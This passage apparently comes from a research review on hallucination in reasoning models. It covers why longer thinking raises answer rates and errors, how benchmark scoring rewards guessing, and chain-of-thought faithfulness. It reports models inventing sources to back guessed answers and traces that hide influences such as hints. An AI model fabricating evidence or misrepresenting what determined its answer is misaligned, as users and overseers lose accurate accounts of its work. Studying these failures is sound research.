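An abstention counts as an error here. A birthday has $m = 365$ possible values, and $\log_2 365$ is about 8.51 bits. If the model has one bit of information about the birthday, its error rate is at least 1 − 2/8.51, or about 76%, however long its chain of thought is.

The true error rate could be much higher than the bound. If the one bit only identifies which half of the year the birthday falls in, the model's best guess is right about once in 180 attempts. If the model has some birthdays exactly and no information about the rest, an average of one bit corresponds to having about 12% of them. The bound is also useless when there are few candidates. With two candidates, it is zero or less even for a model with no information.

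Many real facts aren't arbitrary in this sense. A model that has stored nothing about a particular Brazilian footballer can still guess that his first language is Portuguese. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound for uneven probabilities, and it allows much higher accuracy when one answer is far more likely than the others.

### Why the limit leaves room for recall

The quantity $I$ measures how much information the weights hold, and a direct answer may use only part of it. Suppose the weights hold all 8.51 bits of a birthday, but a direct question draws out only one bit. The direct answer will be wrong at least 76% of the time, but the bound allows a better method to be right every time. Calderon and colleagues found facts like this, which were encoded but not recalled. Zhao and colleagues call questions about such facts compute-limited. They call a question information-limited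 if the model holds little or no information about the fact.

The high pass@k scores that Gekhman and colleagues measured don't conflict with the bound either, because picking out the right attempt requires already knowing the answer.

Nobody can measure $I$ for an ordinary question, so we can't use the bound to tell which kind of question a model got wrong. But the bound does imply that no prompt, however clever, can make up for a missing fact. How much this matters in practice depends on how often models face questions that require facts they lack.

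### Longer thinking in 14 models

Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models closed-book questions from three test sets. They took 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know, such as the highest hockey stadium in India. They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, which require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

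The study used three methods to make the models think for longer. It raised the reasoning-effort setting on models that have one, such as GPT-5, and the thinking-token budget on Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, it added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

The researchers told twelve of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for the other two, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, because those models declined to answer more than 80% of the questions with it. The hallucination rates of these two models therefore aren't comparable with those of the other twelve.

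More reasoning rarely raised accuracy consistently. The model o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy on any of the three sets. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The main exception was the two Gemini 2.5 models, whose accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than six points as the token budget grew from 256 to 1,024, then levelled off. Part of that gain came from avoiding cutoffs, because the smallest budgets often ended these models' reasoning early.

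The hallucination rate often rose at higher effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the rate on SimpleQA increased by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and showed no clear trend for most of the others.

An instruction to abstain can affect a model's hallucination rate more than the length of its thinking does. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of 30.0% with the instruction at its normal thinking length, compared with over 90% at every length without the instruction.

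### More answers, more errors

The hallucination rate is the product of how often a model answers and how often its answers are wrong:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{error rate among answers}.$$

Suppose a model thinking briefly answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 of them wrong. Its hallucination rate is 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%. After longer thinking, it answers 70 questions and gets 48 wrong, so its hallucination rate rises to 0.70 × 0.69 = 48%. Its accuracy also rises, from 20% to 22%, so a table with only accuracy would show a small improvement. But if its first 40 answers stayed the same, 28 of the 30 new ones are wrong.

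The bound makes this trade-off unavoidable when the model lacks information. With one bit of information about each birthday, a model can answer at most about 24% of questions correctly. If it answers 80% of the questions, it must therefore give wrong answers to at least about 56% of all questions.

Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly only when it thought for longer. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95.0% of these questions at low effort and had answered the other 5.0% correctly.

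This figure partly reflects how hard the test was. A new error can come only from a question the model had declined or answered correctly, and Ma and Hewitt's SimpleQA results showed that gpt-oss-20b had answered few correctly. But on FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, too, more than 85% of its new errors came from declined questions. The 25-point rise in its hallucination rate is also too large to explain unless the model declined fewer questions.

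Similarly, the improvements came mostly from the models declining to answer. Of the errors that longer thinking removed for Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, 93.1% became abstentions and only 6.9% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became abstentions.

Voting over several samples had a more consistent effect. Zhao and colleagues tried it on five models, with up to 15 responses per question. Accuracy mostly stayed flat, but the hallucination rate fell for all five, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Again, most of the removed errors turned into abstentions. A model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, splitting the vote so that "I don't know" becomes the most common answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on FACTS Parametric, where two-thirds of its removed errors became right answers.

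### How a guess becomes a certainty

Some reasoning traces suggest how longer thinking leads a model to answer rather than decline. One SimpleQA question is when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an AI society. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer.

At high effort, the model wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005. It then produced a sentence it seemed to recall reading, an entry in Mylopoulos's CV, and the list of Fellows on the society's website, all of which gave 2005, though it had no access to any of these sources. It returned several times to the instruction to answer only when sure, and usually responded by "checking" its memory for more support. It ended up "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

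Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked about the bond set for Jeffrey Epstein in July 2006, which was 3,000 dollars. It declined to answer with a budget of 256 thinking tokens. When the budget was 512, the summary of its thinking described CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents all confirming a figure of 2 million dollars, although the model had no search tool.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A simpler explanation is that having "2005" in the trace makes further mentions of it more likely. The model generated the CV and the list of Fellows after it had written its guess, so they are not independent evidence, although they look like it.

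The researchers also measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers first appeared in its SimpleQA traces. On average, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Counted in tokens, the wrong answer probably appeared later at high effort, because those traces were more than eight times as long, though the researchers describe it as appearing earlier. At high effort, the model wrote a much larger share of the trace after first giving the wrong answer, and it repeated that answer more often.

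None of this proves that the invented support caused the model to answer. To test that, someone would have to remove the support from a trace and see whether the model then declined to answer.

### Switching thinking on and extending it

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that thinking helps models recall facts, mostly because the studies used different baselines. Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, whereas Zhao and colleagues' main experiments compared some thinking with more.

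Zhao and colleagues also tested six models with thinking off, or at the "minimal" setting for GPT-5, and found large gains from switching it on. The table shows SimpleQA results without thinking and with a modest amount of it. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures using the formula above.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Answered (%) | Wrong among answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
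| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 44.6 → 56.3 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 97.4 → 62.7 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 41.7 → 70.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 60.5 → 72.2 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 80.9 → 33.3 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 52.6 → 36.5 | 92 → 91 |

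GPT-5 answered more questions, and a much smaller share of its answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far more questions, but almost the same share of its answers were wrong, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The Qwen3 models became more cautious but no more knowledgeable, probably because models of their size had never stored most of these facts. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts, thinking raised accuracy for all six models, and GPT-5's rose from 14.6% to 64.9%.

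A modest amount of thinking may therefore recover most of the facts that any amount could. After that, a growing share of the remaining questions are ones the model can't answer, and more text produces more guesses. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' result that filler stopped helping after about 2,048 tokens. Another possible explanation is that longer traces recover some facts but lead the model to abandon correct answers to other questions, leaving the average unchanged.

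### Search and rare facts

A search tool adds information that the weights lack, so the limit on a fixed model no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which covers obscure facts that meet several conditions. When the model could search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, moving from the shortest thinking setting to the longest increased reasoning tokens nearly 20-fold, but accuracy stayed the same and the hallucination rate rose by more than ten percentage points.

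The rise from 41.2% to 53.0% came from extra thinking with search already available, not from adding search. The model could use the extra thinking to find and compare documents. The test covered only one model, and its questions were designed to require a search, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be for everyday questions.

The case for looking up rare facts is older than reasoning models. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that includes many about little-known subjects. The models of the time stored such facts poorly, and retrieved text greatly improved their answers. The paper also proposed Adaptive Retrieval, which uses a subject's popularity to decide whether to retrieve text or rely on the model's knowledge. This rule has the advantage of not depending on the model to recognise what it doesn't know.

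The best models now store far more facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the rare facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests, so it is more likely to have trouble recalling a rare fact from Wikipedia than to lack it. But much of what people ask about isn't on Wikipedia, and no model can have stored a document it wasn't trained on.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models often guess when they lack a fact, rather than abstain, because of how developers train and test them. Their statistical argument is that if nothing in the training text distinguishes a true statement from a false one, a model that learns to produce plausible text will sometimes produce the false one. For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, all 365 dates are about equally plausible.

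The other part concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is slightly better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points and the model's answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, guessing pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When it costs three times as much, the threshold is 75%.

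Training can create the same incentive. Ma and Hewitt's reward for recall, for example, gave points for right answers but none for declining to answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human preferences can make this worse, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing benchmarks, because another specialised hallucination test would do little while the popular tests still reward guessing. Zhao and colleagues present their results as evidence for this account. The results fit it, but Zhao and colleagues didn't vary how the models were trained, so the cause of the extra answers remains open.

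*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside a stronger claim, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof doesn't establish how often errors must occur on the questions people ask. The latest test results suggest that the rate can be very low, at least for a model that declines to answer often enough.

### Closed-book results in late 2026

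AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, scores a model by the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a model loses points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026, the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

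Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Based on its net score, it is wrong on about 22% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a published hallucination rate of 11%, measured as a share of the questions it didn't get fully right. Based on that rate and its net score, it gets about 59% of all questions right and about 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest published hallucination rate, at 4%, so it must be wrong on less than 4% of all questions.

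On these figures, Fable 5.1 is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Models that answer more questions correctly have not always made fewer errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the earlier version of the test, Fable 5.1 was right more often than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but had a higher published hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions to about 24%. Anthropic describes the same pattern in a related model, Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain, and its published hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

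OpenAI's models moved the other way. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows the published rate falling from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rises by four percentage points. Wrong answers as a share of all questions must therefore have fallen by more than 40%. A developer can evidently make a model both more knowledgeable and more likely to abstain.

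On the new version of the test, Fable 5.1 scores 68% for accuracy at its maximum effort setting and 67% at the "xhigh" setting, which uses fewer tokens. Extra thinking at the top of the range seems to add very little recall for this much newer model too.

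## How true and false statements affect the final answer

Writing down related facts can help a model recall an answer, but some of those facts may be false. To measure the effect, Gekhman and colleagues took 100 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces for each of their 2,000 questions and checked the facts in them by web search.

### False facts in reasoning traces

The researchers took the facts from the lists they had extracted for their priming experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with a search tool, checked each fact in a separate request and labelled it correct or incorrect, or abstained if it was too vague to judge. The researchers dropped traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't judge. They called a trace clean if every fact in it was correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. The table shows how often each kind of trace led to a right answer.

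| Test set | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Some of the facts labeled "false" may be true but obscure, because the checker had instructions to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence either way. The researchers checked 20 labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 10%.

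A bigger problem is that hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false facts do no harm, so traces with and without them are equally accurate on any given question. On an easy question, 80 of 100 traces are clean, meaning free of false facts, and 90% of all traces end in the right answer. On a hard question, only 20 of 100 are clean, and 10% of all traces end in the right answer. If we pool the two questions, clean traces are right 74% of the time and the others 26%, a 48-point gap due entirely to the difficulty of the questions.

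Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared hallucinated and clean traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and excluded those where every trace succeeded or every trace failed. They then plotted the success rate of each question's hallucinated traces against that of its clean ones and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope would be about 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

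If the lines pass close to zero, a model that answers a question correctly half the time with clean traces would answer it correctly about 42% or 43% of the time when the trace contains a false fact. Based on the pooled figures, the expected accuracy would have been 32% on the first test and 23% on the second. Most of the pooled gap therefore probably came from the difficulty of the questions.

Even the smaller gap may be an overestimate. Ten traces give only a rough estimate of a success rate, and this noise pulls a fitted slope below 1 even when the true rates are equal. The average difference between the two rates would have been easier to interpret. Traces with many facts also have more chances to include a false one. If each fact has a 95% chance of being true, 77% of traces with five facts will have no false facts, but only 60% of those with ten. A model might well list more facts when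 it is struggling, so false facts could accompany wrong answers without causing them. Researchers have to change the facts in a trace to find out whether false ones cause wrong answers.

### Errors in the decisive detail

An older study, *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023), seems to suggest that false statements matter little. It compared background passages written by three language models with Wikipedia passages found by a search system called DPR. A model then used each passage to answer a question from Natural Questions or continue a conversation from Wizard of Wikipedia, with 500 examples from each dataset.

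Automatic scoring measured how often outside evidence supported the passage and how often the final answer was valid. An answer counted as valid if it agreed with the reference answer or, for conversations, if evidence supported the reply. The table gives both measures as percentages for passages written without worked examples.

| Source of passage | Natural Questions: passage supported | Natural Questions: valid answers | Wizard of Wikipedia: passage supported | Wizard of Wikipedia: valid replies |
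|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieved) | **97.8** | 36.9 | **92.0** | 61.5 |
| LLaMA | 94.2 | 42.0 | 89.5 | **63.5** |
| ChatGPT | 83.6 | **43.4** | 88.5 | 59.8 |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4 | 32.5 | 77.9 | 57.0 |

On Natural Questions, passages from LLaMA and ChatGPT were less factual than retrieved passages but led to valid answers more often. On Wizard of Wikipedia, only LLaMA's passages did better than retrieval, and only by two points. FLAN-T5's passages were the least factual and led to the fewest valid answers on both datasets.

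Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that lower factuality "does not significantly hinder downstream tasks" and that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes. For generated text, however, they found that the validity of the answer correlated more strongly with the passage's factuality than with its relevance. On Natural Questions, the correlations were 0.15 for factuality and −0.02 for relevance, measured with Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. On Wizard of Wikipedia, they were 0.24 and 0.09. Only the correlations with factuality were statistically significant. They are weak, but they show that less factual passages tended to go with worse answers.

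For retrieved passages on Natural Questions, relevance mattered more than factuality, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.04. This makes sense because Wikipedia passages are nearly always true, so the main risk in retrieving one is that it doesn't address the question. Falsehood is a bigger risk with generated passages, which are usually relevant.

The study also included few clearly false passages, so we can't learn much from it about how harmful a false passage is. On Natural Questions, evidence contradicted only 2.8% of ChatGPT's passages and neither supported nor contradicted another 13.6%.

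False statements in a generated passage don't always lead to a wrong answer. When the question was who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA's passage named Billy Hill but added some false details, apparently about the recordings. The final answer was still right because those details had no bearing on it. FLAN-T5's passage named Irving Berlin as the songwriter, and the answer was wrong. When the question was what to call rain, sleet or snow that contains a lot of acid, DPR retrieved an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the model wrongly answered "icy rain".

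Counting false statements is a poor way to measure harm, because a false statement may point to the wrong answer or only get a side detail wrong. In their audit, Gekhman and colleagues labeled a trace hallucinated if it contained any false fact of either kind. The average effect they measured could therefore combine a large effect from errors that point to the wrong answer with almost none from the rest.

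*PHRBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it deliberately adds false statements to prompts. The benchmark has 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each comes with one true piece of context and several versions that contain a single false statement. None of these contexts gives away the answer. Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with false context than with true context.

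The most harmful statements misstated a condition of the problem. A model that uses the wrong condition is solving a different problem, so it will often get a different answer. Models kept about 98% of their accuracy when the statements brought in an outdated scientific theory. This fits the song example, since a model can often ignore a theory it doesn't need.

The paper describes stronger models as more vulnerable because they lost more points. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Stronger models lost more partly because they had more right answers to lose. Qwen2.5-72B fell 8.0 points from 52.2%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B fell 4.0 points from 24.6%, so each lost about 15% or 16% of its right answers. In the Qwen3 family, however, the largest model lost a greater share than the smallest, about 19% against 5%.

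Models seldom corrected the false statement openly. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 47% of responses, worked around it in 33% and corrected it in 19%. The largest Qwen3 model corrected it most often, in 39% of responses, but more than a third of those responses still gave a wrong final answer. The researchers supplied all these false statements, and a model might trust text in a prompt more or less than text it wrote itself, so the exact figures may not apply to facts in a model's own trace.

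Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA made more mistakes in longer passages and on topics whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views. Adding worked examples to the prompt tended to make passages longer and less factual. The share of LLaMA's Natural Questions passages supported by evidence fell from 94.2% to 89.0%, although ChatGPT's rose slightly. When a prompt uses related facts to draw out a rare one, the result for rare topics suggests that those related facts are also more likely to be wrong.

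### Building on an earlier error

A false statement can also lead a model to write further false statements. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number was prime, another about whether any US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether twelve listed flights connected two cities.

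ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave "yes" or "no" as their first token more than 95% of the time. Problems like these take several steps, and when the numbers or flight lists are large, a network can't carry out enough steps before its first token. The models therefore often began with the wrong answer and then had to continue from it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677, although the product is 9,685. ChatGPT got 39.9% of all the questions right, and GPT-4 got 16.6%.

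Zhang and colleagues then asked the same models about their false claims in a new session, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 87%. The models could therefore have avoided most of these errors, but they wrote explanations that fitted an answer already in the context. However, the correct reply about a false claim is always "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" would also raise these percentages.

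Asking a model to reason step by step prevents many errors by delaying its answer. With this prompt, the models made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. An early mistake in the chain of thought could still cause later ones. ChatGPT once listed three flights from a city that had only two, then used the invented flight in its next step. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved this kind of error.

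A newer study suggests that the problem persists in current models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 questions to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason before answering. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step. If that step stated a false fact, the larger model turned it into a separate question for the small model. The small model answered this question correctly in nearly 70% of such cases.

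Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to the surrounding text and report further tests that support this. But some of the 70% could be due to chance. A model that recalls a fact correctly 70% of the time, regardless of the surrounding text, would also correct 70% of its errors on a second attempt. Asking for each fact many times, with and without the trace, would show how much the surrounding text matters.

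Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested whether reasoning traces affect final answers by editing the traces. They gave four Qwen3 models questions that require combining several facts, and paragraphs containing the answers. In each finished trace, they replaced the right answer with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, then had the model give its final answer. Depending on the model, 40% to 64% of the answers that had been right became wrong. In 28% to 42% of the edited cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer, even though the paragraphs with the right answer were still in the prompt.

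This is strong evidence that a false statement in a trace can cause a wrong answer, which the audit couldn't show. However, the false statement was the trace's conclusion. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also found that keeping only the last line of the trace gave almost the same accuracy as keeping all of it. Once the trace has reached a conclusion, the model mostly repeats it. A false supporting fact probably affects the answer less, unless the model draws the wrong conclusion from it.

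### Generated text and retrieved text in conflict

Some systems give a model both a passage it generated and a passage from a search, as Yu and colleagues did in their best-performing combination. The two passages sometimes disagree. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied questions where only one of the two led to the right answer. They kept the passages about equally long and put them in random order.

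GPT-4 answered 91.3% of these questions from Natural Questions correctly when the right answer was in the passage it had written, but only 17.7% when it was in the retrieved passage. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same preference for their own passages. They also favoured passages written by other language models, although usually less strongly.

About 15% of the questions involved such a conflict for GPT-4. Its own passage was the right one in 59.5% of them, so it could have matched that accuracy by always trusting its own passage. Based on the published figures, its accuracy with both passages was about 61.5%, so also reading the retrieved passage hardly helped when the two disagreed.

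Tan and colleagues found two likely reasons why models prefer generated passages to retrieved ones. Generated passages resemble the question more closely, and they are complete, whereas search systems often cut passages out of longer documents. Agreement with the model's stored knowledge was not a major cause, because the models still preferred generated passages that contradicted what they would have answered from memory.

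Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing the facts. The models then answered questions from pairs of passages and showed no significant preference for their own versions. Whether a passage was factually correct influenced their answers much more than who wrote it.

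*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger comparison, also found no preference for a model's style of writing. Four models answered questions from the same retrieved documents in fourteen forms, including the originals, short extracts, summaries and paraphrases. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the document still contained the answer. When it did, the wording, structure and length made little difference. Ross and colleagues didn't set true documents against false ones, though, so they didn't test how a model resolves a conflict between them.

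These results can be reconciled, because a paraphrase keeps the content of a human passage, whereas a passage written for a particular question usually answers it directly. The preference Tan and colleagues found probably comes more from that directness than from who wrote the text. Directness would also explain why GPT-4o often followed misleading passages instead of its own statements in Huo and colleagues' tests, where each passage supported a specific wrong answer.

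Li and colleagues also showed that the position of the text matters. They had models write a trace from one version of a passage, then replaced that version with another and asked for an answer. In one direction, the model first saw an altered version, such as one with a false birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon, and then the original. In the other direction, it saw the original first. They tested each direction in two set-ups. In one, the model continued directly from its old trace. In the other, a new request with thinking turned off presented the question, the old trace and then the new passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the new passage, averaged over both directions.

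| Model | HotpotQA: continued from trace | HotpotQA: new request | MuSiQue: continued from trace | MuSiQue: new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | **78.0** | 11.8 | **62.1** |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | **74.2** | 9.5 | **59.5** |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | **60.1** | 10.7 | **40.7** |

In two of the three models, most of the difference came from the order of the texts. The old trace came last when the model continued from it, and the passage came last in the new request. Even in a new request, irrelevant paragraphs made the models more likely to keep the outdated answer. For gpt-oss-20b on MuSiQue, the share of answers that followed the evidence fell from 62.1% to 41.3%.

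Telling the model to verify its reasoning didn't solve the problem, but having it reason again did in most cases. So if there is new evidence after a model has written its reasoning, it is safer to have the model start again than to add the evidence and ask for a final answer.

When the trace and the passage agreed, removing the trace reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both set-ups. So a model can benefit from a trace without always following it when other evidence disagrees. A test that only deletes the trace would not reveal the large difference in the table.

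### Whether the stated facts decided the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer, and even an accurate trace can leave this out. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness by adding hints to prompts, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. The hints often changed a model's answer, but the chain of thought frequently didn't mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found similar omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) reported in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that, even outside such artificial tests, a trace can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

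In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short and made the model answer early. If the answer stays the same after most of the chain is removed, the missing part probably didn't determine it. They found that chains often had little effect on the answer. They tested models that came before today's reasoning models, which benefit from long traces even when the content is meaningless.

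The explanation in a model's final response can leave out an influence that its internal trace records. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a test of twelve reasoning models by Yüksel and colleagues (2026). The models mentioned an influential hint 87.5% of the time in their internal traces but only 28.6% of the time in the responses that users see.

Jeripity Venkata also compared what models write before opposite answers to the same question. Eight models, some of them the same model with thinking on and off, were given questions with a document that contained a false answer. Different instructions led them to accept the document's answer in some cases and reject it in others. In 71 pairs of responses, the same model accepted the false answer to a question in one response and rejected it in the other. With phrases such as "the document says" removed,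 the reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity score of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

In one pair of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked for Tsutomu Seki's occupation and given a false document that called him a politician. Both times, the model wrote that he was a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It then accepted "politician" once and rejected it once, with the same stated confidence. Writing down these facts therefore didn't determine whether the model trusted them or the document.

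The similarity scores are weaker evidence than this example. Two texts about the same person will share most of their words, and a score based on overall meaning can miss a single "not" that changes the conclusion. GPT-4o was an exception because its reasoning did change with its answer, often from specific claims to a statement that it didn't know, though this result rests on only twelve pairs.

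Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence of individual steps. They stopped a trace at each step and had the model finish it 50 times, to see how often it reached the same final answer as the original. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next step, the importance of the step is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability, before the step, of reaching the original answer, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after the step. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

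Only about 2% of steps met this standard in solutions to maths problems by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off. Two steps in one geometry solution looked almost identical, since both suggested a possible error and proposed a check. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94% by uncovering a wrong sign.

Du and colleagues used the same method to test how a hint affects a trace. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly. A hint suggesting that the author was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. It also reduced the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most cases the hint had made the answer nearly certain before the reasoning began, so the reasons in the trace had little effect on it.

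However, a step can score zero and still be necessary, because a low score shows only that the step was predictable. In the problem about Megan's candy, a model has to add 11 and 5 before it can divide by 8. If it is certain to write the correct sum, writing "16" doesn't change the probability of the final answer, so the step scores zero. The study also used small models and mostly mathematics. For factual recall, Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of facts with filler is good evidence that the content of a trace often helps.

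### What a reader can infer from a convincing trace

The text of a trace doesn't reliably show which statements mattered. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps, and the best model reached only about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on solutions with right answers. The study didn't test human readers, but there is little reason to think a person could do this just by reading.

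A reader can still use a trace as a list of claims to check. If the claim the answer depends on is false, there is little reason to trust the answer, but an error in a side detail may not matter. Repeating a claim within a trace adds no support for it, as with the invented sources for the year of John Mylopoulos's fellowship.

An answer is more likely to be right if a checker finds no errors in the reasoning trace, but it may still be more likely wrong than right. On SimpleQA-Verified, 58.6% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash traces in which every checked fact was correct did not end in the right answer.

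## Judgements in medicine and law, and grading other models' answers

Few people can check a reasoning trace about a leukaemia prognosis or a point of company law, so in expert fields it matters whether writing the trace improves the answer. In medicine, the effect seems to depend partly on whether the model has to recall knowledge or read a patient's record.

### Reading patient records

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages. The text came from hospital records, case reports and online consultations, and the tasks included diagnosing diseases, extracting medical terms, assigning codes and summarising documents. One prompt asked for only the final answer, while the other gave the same instructions but asked for step-by-step reasoning first. In both cases, they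 scored only the final answer.

Asking for reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. A few models lost much more, including Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which lost 8.7 points, about a quarter of its score. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. These scores average several measures, including how many words an answer shares with a reference text, so they aren't percentages of right answers.

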